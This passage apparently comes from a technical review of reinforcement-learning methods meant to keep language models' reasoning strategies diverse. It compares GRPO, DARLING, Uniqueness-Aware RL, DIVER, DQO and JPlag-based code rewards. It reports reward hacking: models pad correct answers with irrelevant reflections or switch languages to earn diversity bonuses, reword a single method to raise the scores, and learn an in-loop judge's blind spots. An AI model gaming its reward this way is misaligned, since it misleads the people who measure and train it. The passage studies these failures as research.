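GRPO's narrowing shows up in some of the individual contests. At pass@128, the GRPO models scored lower than their untrained versions on OlympiadBench at both model sizes and on HMMT at 4B. The DARLING models beat the untrained ones in all eight comparisons.

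The largest gains at pass@128 came on HMMT, the hardest of the four tests. DARLING raised the 4B model's score from GRPO's 26.7% to 39.2% and the 14B model's from 34.4% to 50.4%. At pass@1, the 4B model's score rose from 7.1% to 10.3% and the 14B model's from 10.9% to 17.2%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that exploration helps most on hard problems. But each HMMT question is worth 3.3 points, so the gains at pass@128 amount to about four more questions for the 4B model and five for the 14B model. Sampling 256 answers gives a precise estimate of a model's success rate on those 30 questions, but doesn't show how it would do on other questions.

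Averaging the four tests equally gives the 90 questions from the small contests three times the total weight of the 675 from OlympiadBench. If every question counts the same, DARLING's gain at pass@128 falls from 7.6 to 4.6 points on the 4B model and from 10.2 to 5.7 points on the 14B model.

Li and colleagues sampled all these answers at a temperature of 0.6 and did not repeat the temperature check from their writing experiments. Sampling the GRPO model at a higher temperature might reduce the difference at pass@128, but probably not by much, judging by Yue and colleagues' test.

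### Testing Uniqueness-Aware RL in three subjects

Hu and colleagues covered more subjects in a paper published in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B.

| Subject | Training problems | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8,523 of the harder problems in MATH | AIME 2024 and 2025 (60); Humanity's Last Exam, text-only mathematics (856) |
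| Physics | 7,000 textbook problems | OlympiadBench physics in English (236) |
| Medicine | 3,000 case reports | Held-out case reports (897) |

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists. Its medical questions describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis. In one, a man's elbow turns red and blisters after a day of gardening, and the reference answer is a phototoxic reaction.

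In the published training examples, the verifier's reward is looser in physics and medicine than in contest mathematics. One physics problem asks for a proof that a certain product is zero and lists "0" as the answer, so a rollout could earn the full reward with a worthless proof. One medical case ends by naming Castleman's disease as the presumptive diagnosis, which is also the answer. Nearly every rollout will probably get that case right, so the model will learn little from it. There are only five examples per subject, so they don't show how common such items are.

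The list of training settings gives no value for the exponent α, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose one.

### The area under the pass@k curve

Hu and colleagues condense each pass@k curve into one number, the normalized area under it:

AUC@K = 1/(K − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to K − 1, of (pass@k + pass@(k + 1)) / 2

AUC@K is the average height of the pass@k curve between one attempt and K attempts. If a model's pass@1 to pass@4 are 0.20, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.40, the midpoints between consecutive values are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.38, and their average, AUC@4, is 0.32. On 100 questions, an AUC advantage of 0.01 means that the better model solves one more question, averaged over all the attempt budgets.

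AUC@64 gives little weight to small budgets. Pass@1 makes up less than 1% of it, so a model could lose accuracy on a single attempt and still raise its AUC@64. Hu and colleagues therefore also plot the pass@k curves, and report that their method keeps up with the others at small k and outperforms them from about 32 attempts.

The table shows AUC@64. SimpleRL is the paper's name for the GRPO baseline. DAPO is a training recipe that changes clipping and sampling to keep the model's output from becoming too predictable. Forking Token concentrates the updates on the few tokens where the model is most uncertain how to continue. Neither DAPO nor Forking Token compares whole solutions.

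| Model | Training | AIME | Humanity's Last Exam | Physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.555 |
| | SimpleRL | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.228 | 0.560 |
| | Uniqueness-Aware RL | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.236 | 0.564 |
| OLMo-3-7B | None | – | 0.139 | 0.246 | – |
| | SimpleRL | – | 0.155 | 0.263 | – |
| | Uniqueness-Aware RL | – | 0.159 | 0.277 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | None | – | 0.200 | 0.352 | – |
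| | SimpleRL | – | 0.190 | 0.345 | – |
| | DAPO | – | 0.201 | 0.361 | – |
| | Forking Token | – | 0.205 | 0.354 | – |
| | Uniqueness-Aware RL | – | 0.217 | 0.365 | – |

Uniqueness-Aware RL has the highest score in every column, though many of the margins are small. Its lead over SimpleRL on AIME, 0.160 against 0.116, amounts to 2.6 of the 60 questions. With Qwen3-8B, it leads Forking Token by about 10 of 856 questions on Humanity's Last Exam and DAPO by one of 236 questions in physics. Its medical gain of 0.004 over SimpleRL is fewer than four of the 897 cases. The tables have no error bars or repeated training runs, so the smallest of these differences are hard to tell from chance.

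The lead also disappears in two cases at larger budgets, both on Humanity's Last Exam. The trained and untrained Qwen2.5-7B both score 0.291 at K = 256, and the two versions of OLMo-3-7B tie at 0.230 at K = 128. Hu and colleagues write that the gains shrink as K grows to 256. That holds for Humanity's Last Exam, but the margin over SimpleRL grew from 0.044 at K = 64 to 0.062 at K = 256 on AIME, and from 0.008 to 0.043 in physics.

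Part of the margin over SimpleRL comes from GRPO lowering the model's scores. On AIME, SimpleRL scored below the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at every budget, and on Qwen3-8B it scored below the untrained model in both subjects. The AIME gain over the untrained model at K = 64 is 0.029, about two-thirds of the gain over SimpleRL. Li and colleagues' GRPO baseline is harder to beat because it raised pass@1 by 8 points on one model and 13 on the other.

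Hu and colleagues chose to leave some entries in the table blank. OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B already scored between about 75% and 87% on AIME and the medical cases before training, so their curves flatten after a few attempts and the methods are hard to tell apart. The evidence for the AIME gain therefore comes from one model, the oldest of the three. The comparison also omits DARLING, the closest existing method to theirs, which they cite as earlier work.

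### Randomness in the choice of tokens

Hu and colleagues tracked token entropy during training as a further sign of continued exploration. Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over a rollout. It declined steadily for all three models under SimpleRL, but stayed higher and steadier under Uniqueness-Aware RL, and rose in some of those runs.

This is weak evidence about strategies, because mere rephrasing also raises token entropy, as Hu and colleagues themselves point out.

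Smaller updates alone might also protect pass@k. The method never enlarges an advantage and often shrinks it, so it changes the model less than GRPO does at the same learning rate, and a model that changes less keeps more of its original randomness. Chen and colleagues' study of overtraining found that pass@256 falls as GRPO continues for more passes. Staying close to the starting point can't be the full explanation, because on Qwen2.5-7B the trained model clearly beat its starting point on AIME. A GRPO run with a smaller learning rate would separate the effect of the judge from the effect of smaller updates, but the paper doesn't include one.

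### Which human methods the model finds

The most direct evidence about strategies comes from a small check by hand. Hu and colleagues picked 20 challenging AIME problems and collected human solutions to each, typically three to five, from textbooks, official notes and websites. They merged solutions that shared a core idea into a list of known methods. They then sampled 32 rollouts per problem and matched each correct one to a method on the list. The score, cover@32, is the share of listed methods that at least one correct rollout used.

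The trained and untrained Qwen2.5-7B models had equal scores on 16 problems, and the trained model did better on the other four, which were the most complex. On a geometry problem from 2024, the untrained model found two of five methods (one used the power of a point with the law of cosines, the other Ptolemy's theorem) and the trained model found all five. On a combinatorics problem from 2025, the untrained model found one of four methods and the trained model found three, missing only dynamic programming.

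The comparison was with the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether Uniqueness-Aware RL preserves more methods than GRPO. Four wins and no losses is also weak evidence, because if the two models were equally good, all four differences would still favour the trained model by chance one time in sixteen.

Cover@32 also rises when only accuracy improves, because it counts only correct rollouts. Suppose a problem can be solved by five methods, and a model's correct rollouts are equally likely to use each one. If three of its 32 rollouts are correct, they cover 2.4 methods on average. If training raises that to 12, they cover 4.7, even though the model is still equally likely to use each method. The trained model solved more AIME problems within 64 attempts, so some of its extra coverage probably came from higher accuracy. A fair test would compare the same number of correct solutions from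 each model.

### Higher pass@k with the same strategy

The same objection applies to pass@k. Suppose a model always uses coordinates on a geometry problem and gets the algebra right 2% of the time. Its pass@32 is 1 − 0.98³², or 48%. If training makes the algebra more careful and the success rate rises to 4%, pass@32 becomes 73%, even though the model still uses only one strategy. The gains of DARLING and Uniqueness-Aware RL at large k mean that fewer problems have a success rate near zero. Either new strategies or better execution of old ones could cause that.

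Two other findings make it risky to infer the number of strategies from pass@k. Lee and colleagues found that judge-based bonuses can raise accuracy while the number of strategies falls. Methods without a judge also raise pass@k. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) spreads the training signal more evenly over the correct rollouts, and reports better pass@k at large k than GRPO with similar pass@1. The paper credits this to more distinct reasoning, because on AIME the share of equations that appear in only one correct solution was 45% higher than under GRPO. Unique equations can come from different algebra within one method, so this evidence, like the rest, doesn't show that the model used more strategies.

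With 256 attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck despite faulty reasoning, and the verifier accepts it. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that about 93% of audited solutions to MATH problems with correct final answers had sound reasoning. The models mostly solve those problems, however. The share of correct answers with unsound reasoning is probably higher on Humanity's Last Exam, where a 7-billion-parameter model succeeds rarely and only after many tries.

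The same paper shows what a proper count of strategies could look like. It compares GRPO with VEPO, using 32 rollouts per problem on 500 MATH problems, and counts strategies only on the 441 problems where both models had at least eight correct solutions. For each problem, it draws eight correct solutions from each model, sorts them into strategies and repeats the draw 10,000 times, so neither model benefits from having more correct answers. Two mathematicians labelled 600 pairs of solutions as the same strategy or different ones, and their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students in Lee and colleagues' test reached about 0.6 on that scale. The drawback of this design is that it drops the 59 hardest problems, where a rare strategy would be most useful.

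Running this count on DARLING or Uniqueness-Aware RL requires no new tools, since both research groups already had sampled solutions and a judge. The count would need a GRPO baseline, equal numbers of correct solutions, and a judge other than the one that computed the reward. A shared list of human methods would make the results comparable across papers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) offers one with 217 families of strategies for 80 contest problems, taken from the Art of Problem Solving website. The list averages 2.7 strategies per problem and covers four times as many problems as the cover@32 check.

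*Poly-EPO* (2026) also uses a judge to sort solutions by strategy, but its judge compares the techniques used in key intermediate steps as well as the overall framework. It therefore counts differences that Hu and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to ignore. It places two solutions in the same class if they differ only by an arithmetic slip, which is sensible for training because otherwise a mistake would count as a new strategy.

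### Code

*Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar a model's programs are to one another, then trained the model to reduce that similarity. It measured similarity with JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in students' code, rather than a learned judge. JPlag converts programs into sequences of language elements and looks for matching stretches. Its score runs from 0 for unrelated programs to 1 for identical structure, and renaming a variable or adding a comment hardly changes it.

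Le Bronnec and colleagues found that training on correctness alone made programs somewhat more alike. They compared three trained models with their untrained versions on the same tasks from three benchmarks. Diversity fell in 57% of the 2,745 comparisons and rose in 36%, with a small average decline. The narrowing seen in mathematics therefore also occurs in code, but less uniformly.

Their remedy adds a diversity term to the correctness reward. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs in the group, and each program's credit is the amount by which the group's diversity drops when that program is removed. Suppose two of three programs are identical and the third is unrelated to them. The average similarity is 1/3, so the diversity is 2/3. Removing the unrelated program lowers diversity to 0, so its credit is +2/3. Removing one of the identical programs raises diversity to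 1, so each of those has a credit of −1/3. Like other additive bonuses, this term can reward a wrong program for being unusual. When Le Bronnec and colleagues removed the correctness reward as a check, diversity rose sharply and the programs stopped working.

The table compares correctness-only training with the JPlag reward. MBPP consists of short Python exercises, and CodeContests and TACO of harder competition problems.

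| Model and benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | JPlag diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 79.1 → 90.0 | 90.8 → 99.2 | 0.31 → 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, CodeContests | 17.4 → 20.3 | 45.6 → 47.7 | 0.37 → 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, TACO | 29.2 → 30.3 | 58.5 → 68.7 | 0.34 → 0.70 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MBPP | 64.8 → 71.6 | 91.9 → 98.2 | 0.56 → 0.87 |
| OLMo-3-7B, CodeContests | 14.5 → 14.3 | 41.2 → 41.2 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
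| OLMo-3-7B, TACO | 26.3 → 26.0 | 58.0 → 58.9 | 0.43 → 0.55 |

The gains are large on the easy exercises and mixed on the hard problems, where OLMo-3-7B gained almost nothing. Le Bronnec and colleagues checked for luck more carefully than most in the field, repeating the training of Qwen3-4B five times on two benchmarks. On TACO, pass@100 averaged 59.0% with the JPlag reward and 51.2% without it, with a standard deviation between runs of at most 2 points. On MBPP, pass@1 averaged 89.8%, below the 93.2% in their main results, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Raising the temperature did not have the same effect as the JPlag reward. At a temperature of 2, the correctness-only model reached a pass@100 of 92.4% on MBPP, against 99.3% for the model trained with JPlag.

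Rewards based on entropy and on code embeddings gave little or no improvement in a shorter test on MBPP, but a crude reward for words that other programs don't share also gave large gains. Unit tests may make surface measures safer in code than elsewhere, because a program padded with odd text usually fails to run. Programs from the model trained with JPlag were also about as long as the others.

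The diversity of 0.93 on MBPP is still suspect. A typical exercise is to find something like the largest value in a list, and there aren't many ways to do that. JPlag can give a low similarity to two programs that use the same algorithm, as Le Bronnec and colleagues acknowledge, and the model was trained against that score. The same model's Vendi score, a separate measure that uses embeddings to estimate how many effectively different items a set contains, rose only from 1.2 to 2.7.

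One competing method rewards a correct program only if no other program in its group is correct. With OLMo-3-7B on CodeContests, it produced the most varied programs of any training method, as measured by JPlag, but had the lowest pass@100, at 35.0% against 41.2% for rewarding correctness alone.

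## Why measures of wording fail as rewards

Running an equivalence judge throughout training takes a lot of compute, so several research groups have built diversity rewards that need less, using word sequences, embeddings or equations. In mathematics, these measures depend more on how a model writes a solution than on how it solves the problem, and models trained on them learn to vary the writing.

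### Comparing solutions without a judge

The simplest measures count n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. In one test, Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with the share of a rollout's four-word sequences that appear in no other rollout of its group. DIVER adds a diversity score to the right-or-wrong reward and has a text version and an equation version. The text version uses BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how many n-grams one text shares with another. A rollout's diversity is 1 minus its average BLEU score against the others in its group.

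Embedding methods compare vectors instead of words, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduced DQO, which scores a whole group of answers at once. It arranges their similarities in a matrix with one row and one column per answer and takes the determinant, which equals the squared volume that the vectors span. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it falls to 0 as the answers become identical.

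A determinant is 0 whenever two answers are identical, so it catches duplicates that an average distance can miss. In one experiment, a model had to recommend a city to visit. When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues used average distance as the diversity reward, two cities dominated its answers. The determinant produced the widest range.

The basic DQO objective gives every answer in a group the same diversity score, which is the weakness that *Forty Shades of Blue* criticised. The version that Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained with gives each answer its own credit:

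credit_i = log [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

Here L is the similarity matrix, L₋ᵢ is L without answer i, and I is the identity matrix. Adding I keeps the logarithm from going to minus infinity when two answers match. With two answers of similarity s, the credit is log((4 − s²)/2), which is 0.41 for exact copies and 0.69 for unrelated answers.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, divide each rollout's reward by 1 plus the sum of its similarities to the other rollouts. If every similarity were 0 or 1, the divisor would be the size of the rollout's class, as in the 1/n rule. Embedding similarities usually fall between 0 and 1. Suppose six rollouts solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 correctly, each with a reward of 1 before division. Five use the quadratic formula and have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, and the sixth factors and has a similarity of 0.85 to each of them. The five receive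 0.177 each and the sixth receives 0.190, whereas the 1/n rule would give the five 0.2 each and the sixth 1.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns that difference of 0.013 into advantages of −0.45 for the five and +2.24 for the sixth. The advantages would be the same if the sixth rollout had also used the quadratic formula but worded it differently enough to reach a similarity of 0.85. The method therefore depends on the embedding separating strategies from phrasings, an assumption that Chen, Zhu and colleagues list among its limitations.

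Equations look like a better guide to method than words. DIVER's equation version scores a rollout by the share of its formulas that no other rollout in the group contains. Take three rollouts for the same quadratic:

- The first writes x = (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2, x = (5 ± 1)/2, x = 2 and x = 3.
- The second writes x = (5 ± 1)/2, x = 2 and x = 3.
- The third writes (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, x = 2 and x = 3.

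If the program matches formulas literally, the scores are 1/4, 0 and 1/3, so factoring earns the most, as it should. If the second rollout writes 2x = 5 ± 1 instead of x = (5 ± 1)/2, the scores become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3. This change of notation doubles the first rollout's bonus, and the long version of the quadratic formula now earns more than factoring.

*Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) compares solutions step by step. A language model summarises each solution as a list of steps, and an embedding model turns each step into a vector. The measure matches each step of the shorter solution to the most similar step in the longer one and averages the distances. A three-step solution with distances of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40 has a divergence of 0.17 from the longer solution. A solution that only spells out another in more detail should therefore score low. The paper uses the measure to select varied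 training examples, not as a reward.

### Padding after the answer

On open-ended requests, Li and colleagues' four-word bonus roughly matched DARLING on quality, winning 71.9% of the creative-writing comparisons on ArenaHard v2.0 and 53.8% on AlpacaEval. It produced fewer distinct answers than DARLING (3.59 against 5.49), but more than GRPO. DARLING also scored slightly higher on NoveltyBench's measure of distinct four-word sequences (96.0% against 95.6%), although its reward did not measure word sequences.

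The bonus hurt performance in mathematics overall. Averaged over the four contests, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@1 of 22.5% with the four-word bonus, 23.4% with GRPO and 26.9% with DARLING. At pass@128 the bonus averaged 54.5% against 53.4% for GRPO, but that lead comes from AIME and HMMT, which have 30 questions each. On the 675 questions of OlympiadBench, the model trained with the bonus scored 67.5%, below both GRPO (70.4%) and the untrained model (71.1%). When every question counts equally, pass@128 is 65.4% with the bonus and 67.7% with GRPO.

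Li and colleagues read the model's solutions and found that it often earned the bonus with text unrelated to the problem. Sometimes it switched to another language, which shares almost no word sequences with English rollouts. At other times it added reflections on its own performance.

They print one example, in which the model answers a problem about distances in a room. The problem is at the level of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils. The model gives its final answer, 8, and then keeps writing under a series of headings. It describes its assignment of walls to axes as "fuzzy". It writes that it has gained confidence in turning three-dimensional geometry into equations, predicts what similar problems might involve, and mentions moving on to four dimensions someday. It also rates the problem as between easy and hard.

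Under this formula, a model can raise its bonus by adding text that no other rollout contains. Suppose a correct solution contains 300 four-word sequences, of which 120 appear nowhere else in the group, so its bonus is 0.40. If the model adds 100 words of unique reflection, about 220 of 400 sequences are unique and the bonus rises to 0.55. The verifier checks only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize the extra text.

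The same behaviour occurred with embeddings. When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained DQO with a right-or-wrong reward, the model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant content. They switched to a reward model that scores the whole response, even for arithmetic problems. They acknowledge that needing such a reward model limits DQO's use, because reasoning tasks usually rely on right-or-wrong rewards.

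*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, the paper on DIVER, reports the same problem. When all rollouts or only wrong ones received the bonus, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but left accuracy poor. Giving the bonus only to correct rollouts solved both problems in the paper's experiments. That rule can't be enough on its own, because Li and colleagues' four-word bonus also gave nothing to wrong answers and the model still padded its correct ones. DIVER also caps the bonus and lowers its weight as training goes on, which reduces the reward for padding.

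DIVER has a theorem stating that the bonus does not change which behaviour is optimal, but it does not rule out a model changing its text to collect the bonus. The proof relies on potential-based shaping, in which small rewards added along the way cancel out by the end. DIVER's rewards instead add up over a rollout to the diversity of the finished text times a discount factor, so two correct answers that used to receive the same reward can now receive different ones.

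### Shared working and rewording

Padding is the crudest way to raise these scores, but the scores are also inaccurate for ordinary solutions. Lee and colleagues compared bigram distance (based on two-word sequences) and cosine distance with the graduate students' labels for 80 pairs of solutions. Both measures overstated the difference for some pairs and understated it for others, which Lee and colleagues attributed to two causes.

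The first reason is shared scaffolding, which is material that nearly every correct solution to a problem contains whatever its strategy, such as the restated conditions, the usual setup and the boxed answer. To measure it, the researchers took each word in a solution, calculated the share of correct solutions to the same problem that contain it, and averaged these shares over the solution. The median over the 20 problems was 61.2%. Both distances were much worse at separating pairs of solutions with the same strategy from pairs with different strategies on the half of the problems with more overlap. The count includes common words like "the" and symbols like "=", so the 61.2% overstates how much mathematical working the solutions share. The comparison between halves is stronger evidence, though it rests on few problems.

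The second cause is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues rewrote each solution three times without changing its strategy. Light rewrites changed only local wording or notation, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. Heavier ones also made compact solutions wordy or wordy ones compact. After the light rewrites alone, solutions with the same strategy measured further apart than solutions with different strategies, and the heavier rewrites added little. The comparison is slightly uneven because they rewrote only the pairs with the same strategy. It still matches training, where a model can reword any solution.

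The paper's example has three solutions. A and B both use the discriminant, b² − 4ac, which determines how many roots a quadratic has, but they arrange the algebra differently. C uses another method but shares B's notation. Measures of wording rate A and B as more different than B and C, while people judged the opposite.

The same reversal is easy to construct. Suppose the problem is to find the k for which the line y = 2x + k is tangent to the parabola y = x².

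| Solution | Method | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| A | Discriminant | x² − 2x − k = 0; (−2)² + 4k = 0; k = −1 |
| B | Discriminant | −x² + 2x + k = 0; 2² + 4k = 0; k = −1 |
| C | Calculus: the curve −x² + 2x + k must peak at zero | −x² + 2x + k = 0; −2x + 2 = 0; 1 + k = 0; k = −1 |

A and B share one equation out of five, so their distance is 0.8. B and C share two out of five, so theirs is 0.6. A reward based on this distance would be higher for moving every term to the other side of the equation than for switching to calculus.

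### Telling two strategies from three

A measure could be wrong about individual pairs and still be useful if it usually gave a higher score to the more varied set of solutions. To test this on a larger scale, Lee and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem from each of three base models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and had GPT-5.2 sort the correct ones by strategy. They then drew pairs of four-solution sets in which one set used exactly one more strategy than the other, and recorded how often each measure scored the more varied set higher, where guessing would give 50%.

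They tested five measures: bigram distance, a BLEU-based score, cosine distance, the share of distinct equations, and reasoning path divergence. All five did well at separating sets of solutions that used one strategy from sets that used two, but did much worse at separating two strategies from three or three from four. The pattern held with sets of six solutions, with four other embedding models, and on problems from OlympiadBench.

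Part of this drop comes from averaging over pairs rather than from the quality of the measures. Four solutions form six pairs. None of the pairs differ in strategy when all four solutions use the same one, and four differ when the solutions are split evenly between two strategies. A third strategy raises the number to five, and a fourth raises it to six. The average therefore has a signal four times as large when comparing one strategy with two as when comparing two with three or three with four, so even a good but noisy distance would look worse at the finer distinctions. Errors in GPT-5.2's sorting would also affect these comparisons more.

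Lee and colleagues checked whether averaging caused the drop in performance by comparing single pairs of solutions. The measures did about as well on these pairs as they had at telling one strategy from two, and results varied widely between problems. Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem is the distances, not the averaging. But the measures had done well at telling one strategy from two, so averaging could still explain some of the drop. The ranking of the measures is more informative. Plain bigram overlap was the best for two of the three models, cosine distance was the worst for all three, and reasoning path divergence did no better than bigrams despite using a language model to extract the steps.

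Whatever the cause, the finer comparisons matter for training, because a reward that rises when a model adds a second strategy but barely rises when it adds a third does little to encourage the third.

### Coverage after training

Lee and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with DQO and with both versions of DIVER to see whether the number of strategies would fall. They trained on MATH for 100 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. They measured accuracy on OlympiadBench, and coverage on 150 problems that allow at least three strategies and that every 3B model solved at least 16 times in 64 attempts.

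| Training | 3B: pass@1 | 3B: pass@32 | 3B: Cov@16 | 7B: pass@1 | 7B: pass@32 | 7B: Cov@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.302 | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.786 | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.761 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 63.9% | 1.853 | 31.9% | 66.2% | 1.508 |
| DIVER, text | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.519 | 38.4% | 72.2% | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.884 | 39.4% | 71.1% | 1.573 |

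Every trained model used fewer strategies than its untrained version. On the 3B model, DQO and DIVER's equation version kept slightly more coverage than GRPO, and DIVER's text version kept much less. On the 7B model, all three had less coverage than GRPO. Both versions of DIVER had a higher pass@1 than GRPO at both sizes, and DQO had a lower one.

Lee and colleagues repeated the 3B experiment in three ways, and the next table gives the coverage in each.

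| Training | Three runs, mean ± standard deviation | 200 steps | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.129 |
| GRPO | 1.707 ± 0.091 | 1.450 | 1.791 |
| DQO | 1.690 ± 0.141 | 1.587 | 1.766 |
| DIVER, text | 1.613 ± 0.088 | 1.453 | 1.756 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.753 ± 0.124 | – | 1.712 |

The loss relative to the untrained model is well supported, since it appears in every run and under both judges. The evidence for differences between the methods is weaker. Over three runs, the four averages lie within about one standard deviation of one another, so the small leads of DQO and DIVER's equation version in the first table are probably due to chance. Chance probably also explains part of the large deficit of DIVER's text version, which shrinks from 0.27 to 0.04 when Claude Sonnet 5 does the sorting. On the 3B model, these rewards appear to have done no better than GRPO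 at preserving different strategies, and the evidence that they did worse is weak. On the 7B model the deficits are larger, between 0.19 and 0.25, but they come from single runs.

DQO had higher coverage after 200 steps, but it may have kept more strategies simply by changing the model less. Its pass@1 was 25.9% at that point, slightly lower than after 100 steps, while GRPO's had risen to 31.4%. Lee and colleagues may also have tested DQO under unfavourable conditions. They group it with methods that use verifiable rewards, and if they trained it on right-or-wrong scores, they used the setup that its developers had found easy to exploit.

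### Where the extra diversity came from

The text and equation scores that DIVER rewards held up during training and rose between steps 25 and 100, even as coverage fell. Lee and colleagues split the increase in the text score into parts to find out how both could happen.

The score is an average distance over pairs of rollouts. If α is the share of pairs that use the same strategy, the score is α times the average distance within strategies plus (1 − α) times the average distance between strategies. It can therefore rise because the distance within strategies grows, because the distance between strategies grows, or because more pairs use different strategies. Only the last means that the model spreads its answers over more strategies.

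Suppose the share of pairs with the same strategy rises from 60% to 70%, the distance within strategies from 0.50 to 0.60, and the distance between strategies from 0.70 to 0.72. The score then rises from 0.58 to about 0.64, although the model's strategies have become less varied. The greater distance within strategies adds 0.065, the greater distance between strategies adds 0.007, and the larger share of same-strategy pairs subtracts 0.016.

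In the real training run, 80.6% of the gain came from greater distance between solutions that used the same strategy. The equation score behaved similarly. Lee and colleagues compared sets of four solutions that shared one strategy with sets split evenly between two. The share of unique equations hardly changed in the split sets but rose sharply in the single-strategy sets, as the model learned to write the same solution with different equations.

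### What the methods still achieve

These methods still often raise accuracy. On a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, DIVER with both its measures averaged 43.1% over six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO variant that allows larger updates. On three tests of science and general knowledge, it scored 58.8% against 55.2%. Its developers also trained separate models on the groups of rollouts that DIVER's measures scored as more varied and less varied. The model trained on the more varied groups did 1.8 points better in mathematics and 2.6 points better outside mathematics. Variation within one strategy could explain this difference, as it could the gains in pass@k.

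The claims about strategies have less support. The model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ranked solutions from several models and put DIVER's first 76.4% of the time. DIVER's developers conclude from this that their measures capture "not merely surface-level variations". But DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged the solutions on completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, and a model that always used one method could rank first on all four.

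DRA-GRPO improves accuracy only slightly. Adding it to GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters raised the average over five tests from 54.8% to 56.7%. The model solved two more of the 30 AIME questions, one more of the 40 AMC questions and one more of the 500 MATH questions, and its scores on the other two tests did not change. Adding it to a GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation raised the average from 56.0% to 58.2%. In the abstract of the version published in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that GRPO ignores "equally valid but structurally novel strategies" and that their method covers good answers better, but the evidence they cite there is accuracy. Lee and colleagues did not train a model with DRA-GRPO, so its effect on coverage is unknown.

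DQO's developers tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With ten attempts, DQO scored 91.2% and GRPO 87.9%, but GRPO with an entropy bonus scored 92.6%. The share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Little of that increase can reflect new strategies, because Lee and colleagues' filter found only 9 of 1,319 GSM8K problems that allow three or more strategies. The filter also rejects problems with very short solutions, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

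Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mathematics with definite answers, used small and medium-sized models, and tested only some of the available measures and training methods. They also offer no general method for preserving different strategies during training. DIVER's developers propose several improvements, including replacing their text and equation scores with a language-model judge, which Lee and colleagues later tested.

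## When the model learns the judge's blind spots

Measures of wording failed as rewards because a model could raise them without changing how it solved a problem. Lee and colleagues tried rewarding strategies directly, using a judge that sorts solutions by method, but coverage fell further than it did under ordinary GRPO.

### A strategy judge in the training loop

Three runs kept the set-up of the earlier 100-step experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, but replaced DIVER's score with a bonus based on a judge's classes. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sorted the correct rollouts using the prompt written for GPT-5.2, with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before its answer. The first run used the 1/√n bonus, where n is the size of a rollout's class. The second used the smoothed version with its constant set to 2, and the third used 1/n.

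After training, "Rewarding Different Reasoning Strategies with Learned Equivalence Judges" measured Cov@16 twice on the same 150 problems. One count came from the in-loop judge, the Qwen model that had computed the reward, and the other came from GPT-5.2, a held-out judge not used in training.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Cov@16, held-out judge | Cov@16, in-loop judge | Held-out minus in-loop |
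|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.302 | 2.031 | +0.27 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.786 | 1.702 | +0.08 |
| Judge bonus, 1/√n | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.426 | 1.657 | −0.23 |
| Judge bonus, smoothed | 29.4% | 64.3% | 1.499 | 1.786 | −0.29 |
| Judge bonus, 1/n | 29.5% | 66.2% | 1.492 | 1.708 | −0.22 |

All three bonuses raised pass@1 by nearly two points over GRPO, but the held-out judge found between 1.43 and 1.50 strategies per 16 correct solutions, compared with 1.79 after GRPO and 2.30 before training. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned the in-loop judge's particular preferences and wrote solutions that only this judge counted as different.

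### Did the model exploit the judge?

The last column of the table is the best evidence for that conclusion. GPT-5.2 found more strategies than Qwen in the two models that had never trained against Qwen, and fewer in all three that had. Both judges used the same prompt, so a difference in definitions can't explain the reversal. In the run with the 1/√n bonus, coverage fell by 18% according to Qwen, the in-loop judge, and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, the held-out judge. Within the first few steps of that run, GPT-5.2 went from finding more strategies than Qwen to finding fewer.

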